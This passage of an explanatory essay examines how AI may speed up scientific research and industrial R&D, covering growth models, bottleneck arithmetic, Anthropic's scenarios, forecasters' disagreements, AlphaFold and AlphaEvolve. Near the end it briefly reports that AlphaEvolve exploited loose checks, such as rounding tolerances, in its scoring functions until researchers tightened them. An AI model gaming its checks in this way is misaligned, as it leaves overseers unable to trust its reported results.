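# AI and the pace of scientific research and industrial R&amp;D, and how large technology companies might use it

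## What is R&amp;D, and how would we know that it had sped up?

Research and development (R&D) is work done to gain new knowledge or to turn knowledge into new products and processes. Universities, government laboratories and companies all do it, and economists generally regard it as the main source of long-run growth in living standards. AI systems now take part in much of this work, and informed people disagree widely about how much they will speed it up. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote two forecasts from 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise the economy's productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. He left out faster science because large effects from it seemed unlikely within the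 decade. The forecasts differ partly because the two men disagree about AI and partly because one forecast is about discoveries in biology and the other is about output per unit of input across a whole economy. Discoveries in biology could speed up greatly while the economy's productivity rises very little.

### What counts as R&D

The standard definitions come from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for statisticians who measure research spending, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Work counts as R&D if it aims at new findings, starts from ideas that are not obvious, has an uncertain outcome, follows a plan and a budget, and yields results that others could reproduce. Copying a competitor's product is therefore not R&D, while a properly recorded experiment can be, even if it refutes its hypothesis. The manual also ties creativity to people and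 requires every R&D project to include a human researcher, a rule that will need some thought if software starts to conceive and run experiments by itself.

The manual distinguishes three types of R&D by how people expect to use the results. Basic research seeks new knowledge of how things work, with no particular application in mind. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new products or processes or improve old ones. With plastics, for example, studying how a class of chemical reactions behaves under various conditions is basic research, tuning one of those reactions to produce a polymer of the right strength is applied research, and scaling up the tuned reaction from the laboratory bench is experimental development. The OECD warns against treating the three types as a fixed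 sequence, since development work often raises questions for basic research, and basic research sometimes leads straight to a product.

### One project, from question to factory

Suppose a company wants a battery that charges faster. Its chemists begin by asking which solid materials let lithium ions through quickly, and they search the literature in case another laboratory has already found the answer. Their reading suggests a hypothesis that swapping some of the sulphur atoms in a known crystal for chlorine will open easier paths for the ions. They design an experiment to test this, then go to a wet lab, a laboratory where people or robots handle physical samples. There they weigh out powders, fire them in a furnace and measure how well each sample conducts the ions. They then analyse the results, which may show that the chlorine improved conduction, or that damp air spoiled half the batch.

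The best sample goes into a prototype cell, which has to survive repeated use. A thousand rounds of charging and discharging, at four hours each, take about five and a half months, unless the engineers have a quicker test they trust. The company then tries to make the material by the kilogram. If it cracks or costs too much, the chemists go back to making samples. Agrawal and colleagues divide the scientific part of such a project into finding a question, finding an idea, designing a test and testing, and they too expect a lot of backtracking. The last stage, testing, is one form of validation, which means finding out whether an idea or prediction is true or works, by proof, program test, experiment or trial.

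R&D ends before a product goes on sale. Once the work is no longer novel, the OECD classes the remaining steps, such as equipping the factory, as ordinary pre-production. Market research and patent applications also fall outside R&D. The company still has to spend time on these steps, so speeding up R&D does not by itself speed up the product's launch by as much.

Three kinds of AI system can help with this work. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general system that has learned largely from text and code and can read, write, reason and program. It might summarise the literature or write the analysis code. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools that plans and carries out many steps by itself. A specialised scientific model does one kind of prediction or design. AlphaFold, whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts a protein's folded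 shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes new crystal structures, which is closer to what the battery chemists need. People also combine these systems. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), describes ChemAgents, a Chinese-British system in which a language model directs a robot chemist that makes compounds and improves the recipes.

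### From hours saved to economic growth

An acceleration factor is how many times faster a task, a project or a whole field progresses with AI than without it. The factor can differ widely among the three.

The time saved on a task is the easiest thing to observe. A researcher can time people doing the same job with and without an AI tool. This doesn't show what people do with the time they save, or whether the task was worth doing, which it may not be if they are writing up a false result.

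Counting projects can help show whether researchers use the time AI saves them to do more research. Finished projects are a better measure than started ones, because starting a project takes little effort. A laboratory that starts twice as many projects but finishes the same number has mostly added to its backlog. Even a finished project may leave its question unanswered.

Papers and patents are popular measures because databases already hold them. Stanford HAI, which tallies AI-related papers, cautions that their number gives little indication of the quality of the discoveries in them. Patent counts miss ideas that companies keep secret or cannot patent, and the trend in patents per dollar of R&D depends on which firms are counted. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched patents to US Census Bureau records of private firms with employees.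 It found that patents per dollar of R&D fell over the decades among companies listed on the stock market but rose among all firms.

Confirmed discoveries, meaning results that have been validated, are closest to what most people mean by scientific progress. They are slow to arrive and hard to add up, since one may matter a thousand times more than the next. The count also omits negative results that save others from a dead end. In its review of 2025, Stanford HAI called the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries short and pointed to a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test.

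Some invented numbers for the battery company illustrate that gap. Its test rack holds 50 cells and each test takes about half a year, so it can test 100 materials a year. One material in 50 passes. Finding and writing up a candidate material takes a chemist 20 hours, and the team has 2,000 hours a year for this work. An AI system then cuts the 20 hours to 4.

| Case | Hours per candidate | Candidates proposed a year | Candidates tested a year | Confirmed materials a year |
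|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| With AI, same number of candidates | 4 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| With AI, saved time spent on more candidates | 4 | 500 | 100 | 2 |
| With AI, and candidates twice as likely to pass | 4 | 500 | 100 | 4 |

In the second row, the chemists save 1,600 hours a year. The acceleration factor is 5 for the task but 1 for confirmed discoveries. If the chemists spend the saved hours on more proposals, they add 400 untested candidates a year to a waiting list. Discoveries rise only in the last row, where the AI system improves the choice of what to test. If its suggestions were half as good as the chemists' own, the company would save just as many hours but confirm one material a year instead of two.

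The number of new products shipped depends on factories, regulators and customers as well as on R&D. This measure misses research that won't be used for decades, and it counts a new colour of casing the same as a new battery. It also includes some products that involved no R&D, because a firm can innovate by buying better machinery or training its staff.

The measure furthest from research itself is the productivity of the whole economy. Economists usually track total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. It covers every industry, barely captures things that people use for free, such as web search, and changes for many reasons unrelated to research, including regulation and competition. A change in how laboratories work could take many years to show up in it.

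### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Much of the interest in faster research comes from evidence that research has been yielding less and less for the effort that goes in. The best-known case for this is that of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from a simple version of the idea production function, the equation economists use to relate new ideas to research effort:

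growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means the improvement obtained per unit of research effort. Nobody can observe it directly, so the economists calculate it by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers, both of which can be measured. They base the effective number on R&D spending, adjusted for wages, rather than a headcount. A less talented researcher earns less and so adds less to the total.

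Bloom and colleagues' clearest example is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers working to keep up that pace grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of roughly 7% a year. Farming shows a similar pattern. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same rate of growth.

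Their measure has drawn a good deal of criticism, mainly over what they count as an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), point out that the chip result assumes that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster with 18 times as many researchers. The data on chips cannot settle which assumption is right. The critics add that Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips and crops but the plain number of years of life saved for medicine. They also distrust total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. It has been flat in Italy since 1970, and few people would conclude that Italian technology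 has not advanced since then.

Bloom, Jones and their co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit. They care about exponential growth because it underlies more than a century of rising living standards, and if an industry needs exponentially more research to get even linear improvement, exponential growth is harder still. They also asked whether anyone really believes that as many researchers worked on chips in 1975 as in 2005. This reply seems to defend the finding well but the title less well. The original paper concedes that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been more accurate.

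More recently, Fort and colleagues have accepted this pattern but disputed its cause. In their own data, R&D has risen threefold since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. But they argue that dividing growth by R&D treats growth as if ideas alone produced it. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on this research in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of breeders who produce better seed every year but look unproductive because farmers don't buy it and yields stall.

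Fort and colleagues study the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth, using patents to measure ideas. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents; by the 2010s the figure was 4.8%. The link from patents to growth in sales per worker also held up and was strongest in the most recent years, but the growth that patents do not account for declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, likewise finds that R&D now yields more, and adds that the results of R&D go out of date faster as rivals overtake them.

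As Fort and colleagues acknowledge, patents cover only some of the ideas in an economy, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones that are never patented and have become scarcer. Their estimates are also correlations within firms. But if firms were simply patenting more trivial things, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, and it did not. None of this refutes the claim that steady growth now takes far more research than it used to, but the explanation that ideas have become scarcer is much less certain.

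This difference affects what we can hope for from AI. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that a tool that doubled research productivity once across the economy would make up for about 13 years of decline, after which staying level would take another doubling. On Fort and colleagues' account, more ideas would still help the firms that have them, but much of what slows growth lies outside the laboratory, so faster research would not remove it.

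## How could AI speed up research, and what would limit the gain?

Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity from growth and research effort, but their sum does not explain what makes it rise or fall. For that, most economists who study growth use some version of an idea production function that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, put forward in the 1990s:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

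A is the stock of ideas, or loosely the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive. L is research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers. θ (theta) is the general efficiency of research and covers everything the other symbols leave out, such as the quality of instruments.

The exponent λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, describes how the output of new ideas rises with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only 1.41 times as many, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did in biology, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because the easy ones have already been found.

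Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = θ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a one-off doubling of research effort permanently raises the growth rate. Agrawal and colleagues use this case in their model. If φ is below 1, A stays in the denominator. Doubling L then raises the growth rate at once, but A also grows faster, and the larger A lowers the growth rate again. In the long run the growth rate settles at λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of research effort. A one-off doubling leaves n unchanged, so it does not change long-run growth, but the level of technology ends up 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times what it would otherwise have been.

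The table shows how quickly the boost fades, assuming that λ is 1 and that research effort grows at the same rate before and after the doubling. That rate is just high enough to have kept technology growing at 2% a year before the doubling.

| φ | Growth just after doubling | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Eventual gain in the level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | no limit |
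| 0 | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2 times |
| −2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.26 times |

The bottom row is probably closest to Bloom and colleagues' view of the American economy. If research effort has to grow by about 5.3% a year, doubling every 13 years, to keep technology growing at a little under 2%, then φ is about −2. If Fort and colleagues are right that growth slowed partly for reasons outside research, φ is higher and a boost would last longer.

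If AI systems keep getting better and cheaper, they could provide more than a one-off boost. Effective research effort could grow faster year after year, and growth would stay higher for as long as that lasted. With φ at −2, research effort would have to grow by about 30% a year to sustain growth of 10% a year, a rate Jones has used in a thought experiment about AI. That is far faster than the number of human researchers has ever grown over a long period, though not obviously too fast for software. The process could also reinforce itself if better technology makes better AI researchers, which is why AI that improves AI gets so much attention.

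### Where AI enters the equation

The simplest way to include AI is to count it as research labour. An AI agent that reads papers, writes code and analyses data adds to L, and a company can run thousands of copies. How much they add depends on λ. Copies of one model may well propose more similar experiments than human chemists, whose educations differ. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), a paper on how AI changes companies' research choices, cites concerns that scientists with similar AI tools will converge on the same ideas. If λ were 0.5, increasing research effort 16-fold would increase the flow of new ideas only fourfold.

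AI could also raise θ by making the search for ideas more efficient, which is the effect Agrawal and colleagues emphasize most. They see research at the frontier as a search through an enormous number of combinations of existing knowledge. A chemist who can combine any five of 100 known ingredients has about 75 million possible recipes, even before varying the proportions. The battery company in the last section, which can run 100 tests a year, would need about 750,000 years to try them all. A model that predicts which recipes are likely to work lets the chemists use their 100 tests on the most promising ones. It can score recipes that people suggest or propose new ones, and Agrawal and colleagues treat both as prediction.

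They write the productivity of science as a product, α · β · γ · δ, with one term each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and testing. AI may raise these terms by very different amounts. They expect larger gains in biology, which has abundant data, than in physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are rare. They also expect larger gains in designing molecules than in choosing questions. Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, however low the others are. Multiplying the terms is a rather optimistic assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with their own warning that a weak stage can hold back the rest.

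Agrawal and colleagues also assume that AI will struggle to match human judgement for about the next ten years. By judgement they mean the ability to weigh what matters, read the context and guess at causes when data are scarce. The gains in their model therefore depend on how many scientists know how to use AI well. They acknowledge that this limit on AI is an assumption, and if AI acquires such judgement sooner, their model will understate what it can do.

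A third possibility is that AI is a new method of invention. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern made this argument in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), building on the economist Zvi Griliches's 1950s work on hybrid corn. Hybrid corn was a technique that plant breeders could use to produce a suitable variety for each region. If machine learning is similar, it will improve research in many fields at once and continue to do so as people adapt it to each field. In the equation, this might appear as a series of increases in θ, or as a higher φ if AI makes old knowledge easier to use. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern also expected companies to race for control of the data and algorithms the method depends on, in which case its benefits might spread less widely than those of hybrid corn.

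### Bottleneck tasks

The idea production function treats research effort as a single quantity, although a real project consists of many tasks and AI helps with some more than others. A bottleneck task is a necessary step that stays slow and so limits the whole project however fast the others become. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, the acceleration factor for the project is

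1 / ((1−s) + s/k)

The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten months and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. Those five months of work now take half a month and the rest still takes five months, so the project takes 5.5 months and is 1.82 times faster. If AI makes nine months of the work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months and is 5.26 times faster.

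| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

If AI speeds up half the work, an infinitely fast AI helps only slightly more than one that is ten times faster than a person. Extending AI to more tasks can matter much more. Raising the share of work it speeds up from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum overall speedup, from 10 times to 20 times.

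Sceptics about AI in biology rely heavily on this formula. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a biomedical project. Making them 100 times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5%. A grant, if awarded, would still take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and mice with the right genes would still take many months to breed. The 5% is hypothetical, and AI already helps with other parts of a project, such as data analysis. But any step that AI doesn't speed up still limits how much faster the whole project can go.

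Blekhman also gives an example that shows how the formula can mislead. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company got most of its speed from keeping animals on site, arranging approvals in advance and having veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits the speed-up to this reorganisation rather than to AI. That seems right, but the example also shows that companies can speed up the slow steps. When design becomes very fast, they have more reason to spend money on doing so.

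The formula also describes how long a single project takes, not how much a laboratory produces. Researchers can work on something else while the mice are breeding, so a team may finish many more projects a year if it has enough cages, even if each project takes almost as long as before. AI that chooses better experiments can also remove slow steps, which the formula misses unless s and k account for it.

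### How well can one kind of work replace another?

Economists allow for some flexibility between tasks. When computer simulations become cheap, a chemist can run more of them and do fewer experiments, up to a point. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easy such switching is. At zero, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions and no amount of simulation makes up for a missing experiment. The higher the elasticity, the more easily cheap work can stand in for expensive work. If AI makes a share s of the work k times cheaper, a laboratory with a fixed budget can increase its output by a factor of

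1 / [(1−s) + s·k^(σ−1)]^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at zero this is the bottleneck formula again. As σ approaches 1 it becomes k^s.

| Elasticity | s = 0.5, k = 10 | s = 0.5, k without limit | s = 0.9, k = 10 | s = 0.9, k without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 7.9 | no limit |

The elasticity makes only a moderate difference for a tenfold improvement, but an enormous one for very capable AI. If it is below 1, the gain has a ceiling, which can be high; at 1 or above there is no ceiling. Much of the disagreement among economists about the long-run effects of AI is about whether the elasticity is below 1 in practice, and how quickly AI can take over more tasks.

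In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth can speed up without limit if machines do all the work of finding ideas. But the three economists thought it more likely that some tasks would remain hard to improve, and that growth would then depend on those tasks. This is because of an effect called Baumol's cost disease. As a task becomes cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further improvements to it matter less. For example, food production per farm worker has risen many times over, and as a result farming is now such a small part of a rich economy that doubling its productivity again would barely affect total output.

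In 2026, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to data. In it, AI can automate tasks both in making goods and in finding ideas, but the tasks substitute poorly for one another, so those still done by people limit output. Agrawal and colleagues report that growth in this model speeds up slowly, with output 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Jones takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously, but in a separate paper that year he calculated that output would rise by only 50% if machines did all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, at unlimited speed. The bottleneck formula gives the same answer, since 1/(1−⅓) is 1.5.

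These results depend on how fast automation spreads from one task to the next. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Davidson and co-authors finds that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks, provided AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In both papers, slow tasks limit output for as long as they stay slow, but the papers differ on how long that is. History is a limited guide, because earlier machines automated particular tasks over decades, and there is no precedent for a general system learning new tasks as fast as language models have.

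### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic has tried to estimate these effects field by field in *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones (who also wrote with Aghion in 2017), Lukas Althoff and colleagues. The study combines records of how researchers use the company's models with a survey of 528 scientists and an economic model.

The model starts from SciNet, a database of 7,262 research tasks with estimates of the time scientists spend on each. The researchers used a language model to rate how well AI can do each task. They then matched the survey's five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, to the tasks and counted them as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the human hours. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the study, reports that AI with present capabilities could take over 27% to 52% of research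 hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%.

The researchers then assume that an hour of a scientist's time costs $95, an hour of an AI agent's time costs $30, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of a scientist's work. The agent therefore does that work for $6, about one-sixteenth of what the scientist costs. In the model, the research budget stays fixed and scientists spend the savings on more research.

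In the first scenario, all scientists use today's AI wherever it can help. In the second, AI does three-quarters of all non-physical work by itself, and in the third it does all of it. People do the physical work, such as purifying a chemical, in all three scenarios. The table gives the acceleration factor for a field's research output, as reported by 新智元.

| Field | Present AI, used everywhere | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
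|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | almost 8 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

The bottleneck formula comes close to the numbers in the first scenario. With s at 0.52, the highest share of hours in any field, and k at 16, it gives 1.95. With s at 0.27, it gives 1.34, close to the study's lowest result, which is 1.35 for the arts. The arts and chemistry start out with similar gains, but for different reasons. In the arts, AI is not yet good at tasks such as interpreting paintings, but physical work doesn't limit the gain, so the arts also reach 15 or 16 in the third scenario. Chemistry is limited by physical tasks, which take up 38 to 41% of people's research hours in chemistry, biomedicine, materials science and agriculture.

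For these laboratory fields, the simple formula allows a factor of at most 2.5, even if AI were free, but the study arrives at 3 to 4. Hermle and colleagues must therefore assume that cheap work can replace some of the expensive work. An elasticity of 0.5 would give 3.3, which is within their range. This assumption is uncertain because it is hard to know how far a chemist can replace experiments with calculation, and the answer probably varies a lot between, say, predicting a crystal's structure and finding out whether a drug damages the liver.

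The ceiling of 16 is the ratio of the two costs, $95 and $6. If the cost of AI halved, fully automated fields would reach about 32, but laboratory fields would rise only from 3.3 to 3.9, assuming the same elasticity of 0.5.

PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean developer community's summary, explains that Hermle and colleagues present all this as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts. Some of the assumptions favor AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that the model does not fully count the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. A statistician who produced 16 times as many analyses would not necessarily make 16 times as many discoveries, for the reasons that λ captures. The assumption that physical work stays as slow as it is now has the opposite effect, because it rules out automated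 laboratories, where robots run the experiments. Two other reasons for caution are that Anthropic sells the product it is studying and that a language model produced many of the underlying measurements.

About 40% of the scientists in the survey expected AI to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and about 64% expected this by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. Radar Digital reports that most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already knew AI well. They may therefore be more optimistic than scientists in general.

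### Competition and the choice of projects

Faster research might also change what companies choose to work on. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that invent by combining ideas. Combinations of ideas from distant fields are more likely to fail, but the ones that succeed are more radical and more profitable. The inventor has a monopoly until someone invents something better.

AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which should encourage bolder research. But it does the same for every competitor, so innovations arrive more often, monopolies end sooner, and a firm has less time to earn back the cost of a risky project. Under certain conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI starts to take over research tasks, then turn to small, safe improvements once automation passes a certain level. Technological progress may still speed up overall, because many small steps can add up to more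 than a few large ones. In some of the researchers' simulations, however, growth rises and then falls. The researchers also find that if each innovation adds less than a certain amount to knowledge, firms choose more incremental research than would be best for society.

This does not depend on bottlenecks. Bazzichi and colleagues assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so nothing in the research process puts a ceiling on the gain. They also describe work by the economist Joshua Gans that finds the reverse order, with modest AI leading scientists towards incremental work and only very capable AI leading them towards novel questions. Both are theoretical models, and it is too early to tell which describes real laboratories better. Still, the argument is a good reason to consider the size of a company's innovations as well as their number.

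### What the forecasters disagree about

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speedup for the whole field. This would happen only after "powerful AI" exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. He accepts that cells take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run and data can be scarce. But he thinks much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR, that make many others possible. He argues that scientists could have made some of these discoveries years earlier, which suggests that a shortage of talented researchers was holding biology back. He also imagines an AI that runs the whole research process, including telling people or robots which experiments to do and inventing better ways to do them.

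Figures from Amodei's own company show how large a gain this last part must provide. Suppose that 40% of the work in biology is physical, that AI makes the rest 16 times cheaper, and that no kind of work can replace another. To reach a factor of 10, biologists would also have to make the physical work more than six times as productive, by doing it faster or by needing fewer experiments for each discovery. This is conceivable, because choosing experiments better has the same effect as running them faster. Some of the discoveries Amodei has in mind worked this way, such as cheap gene sequencing, which let biologists learn far more from each sample. But this is a much stronger claim than that AI can do the thinking, and he supports it with historical examples rather than measurements. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest discounting such forecasts somewhat, because the heads of AI companies may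 be too optimistic, and optimism helps them raise money.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. So they can agree with Amodei about how clever the models will be and still disagree with him about the next ten years of medicine. They differ over whether greater intelligence can overcome the delays caused by slow institutions.

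Computers took years to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, and Blekhman attributes them to companies that had by then reorganised their work around computers. He expects science to follow the same course, perhaps more slowly. This precedent supports Kapoor and his co-authors on timing, but the optimists on the eventual size of the effect. The comparison is weaker if AI can do some of the reorganising, which computers in 1987 could not do.

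Daron Acemoglu's estimates are small for another reason. As Bazzichi and colleagues explain, he thinks that companies can profitably hand only a small share of the economy's tasks to AI, and that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are unusually easy for AI. He puts the ten-year gain in total output at no more than 0.90%, and gets his 0.55% for productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that companies can profitably hand over by the average saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%.

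Acemoglu and Amodei disagree chiefly over whether a ten-year estimate can leave out faster science. Charles Jones also disagrees with Acemoglu on this, since Jones treats the production of ideas as the main way AI could affect growth. Acemoglu's position on this point looks less secure than it did in 2024, because AI systems can now do far more research tasks. But productivity figures respond so slowly to changes in research that his estimate could prove about right even if his view of science is wrong.

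In *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will have very large economic effects, but mostly by doing ordinary work rather than R&D. They think R&D accounts for less of past growth than people suppose, and that investment in equipment and buildings accounts for a good deal. They also point out that researchers don't only reason, but also handle equipment, manage people and deal with suppliers. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total. The United States spends roughly 3.5% of its output on R&D, while pay for all work takes up more than half.

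Comparing spending in this way probably undervalues research. Unlike an hour of a truck driver's work, a good idea can be used by everyone indefinitely, and much of its value goes to people who did not pay for it. In the equation at the start of this section, new ideas are the only source of lasting growth in technology. Erdil and Barnett's case is stronger on timing. If physical and social tasks are the bottlenecks in research, AI that can do them will also be able to work in warehouses, hospitals and offices, so research and the wider economy would be automated at about the same time. Amodei's forecast depends on AI transforming biology early, whereas Erdil and Barnett doubt that anyone can fully automate research without automating most of the economy. They agree with Acemoglu that most of the value of AI does not lie in faster science, but disagree completely with him about how much ordinary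 work AI will be able to do.

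## Which parts of research can AI systems already do?

AI systems already do some of the work at most stages of a research project. Their methods differ most in how people check the answers. A programmer can run a new program and see at once whether it beats the old one. Testing a new idea about liver disease takes living tissue and weeks of laboratory work. The only quick way to judge whether an economics question is worth studying is to ask other economists.

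### Predicting the shape of a protein

AlphaFold, a specialised scientific model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to have to find by experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists traditionally find that shape by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, which can take months or years. Given the sequence of amino acids as a string of letters, AlphaFold returns three-dimensional positions for the protein's atoms.

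John Jumper and colleagues explained the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The software first searches databases for similar chains in other species and lines them up. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from the many thousands of protein shapes biologists had already worked out. It estimates how the parts of the chain lie relative to each other, turns this into coordinates, and feeds the answer back through itself a few times to improve it. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes the organisers kept secret, AlphaFold's typical error along the backbone of the chain was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom,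 compared with nearly three ångströms for the next best entry.

Every prediction comes with two sets of confidence scores. The first rates each amino acid from 0 to 100. Above 90, the local shape is usually very accurate. Below 50, biologists should ignore the predicted shape, and that stretch of the protein often has no fixed shape. For each pair of amino acids, the second set estimates how far off one would be if the other were placed exactly right.

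The second set of scores matters for a protein made of two solid lumps with a floppy link between them. AlphaFold may draw both lumps correctly, with scores above 90 in the first set, and still place them almost at random relative to each other. The picture looks just as convincing whether the placement is right or wrong. A chemist who looked only at the first set could spend a year designing a drug to fit a nonexistent gap between the lumps.

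AlphaFold's confidence scores can be wrong. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024) and found substantial errors in about a tenth of the most confident ones. AlphaFold also usually predicts a single shape for a protein, although many proteins change shape as they work. Biologists still have to decide which protein to study and find out what it does.

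### Searching by writing programs

AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, is more general because it can work on any problem whose answers a computer can score. As Alexander Novikov and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and adds a scoring function, which is code that runs each new version and returns a number. One of their test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The scoring function for this problem checks that no circles overlap or extend outside the square, then adds up the radii.

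AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with a few other good ones as examples. A language model suggests changes to the code. The scoring function tests the result, starting with quick checks that reject clearly bad versions, and the database stores the better programs as parents for the next generation. It also keeps some programs that work in unusual ways, since the search could otherwise get stuck on small variations of one early success. A fast version of Google's Gemini model supplies most of the suggestions, and a slower, stronger version occasionally adds better ones.

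This loop raised the best known total for the circles from 2.634 to 2.635. A more important result was a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. AlphaEvolve also matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, and beat it on about a fifth. Google has also used it to save computing power in its own data centres.

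The language model can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm, because the scoring function discards its failures, but a mistake in the scoring function is much worse. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found it very good at exploiting loose checks, such as a tolerance for rounding errors. They had to tighten the checks and start again.

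The method also needs scores that are fast and cheap to obtain, which rules out the battery company's half-year tests. The company could let AlphaEvolve use scores from a computer simulation of the battery instead, but materials that do well in the simulation might not do well in a real battery.

### Proposing hypotheses

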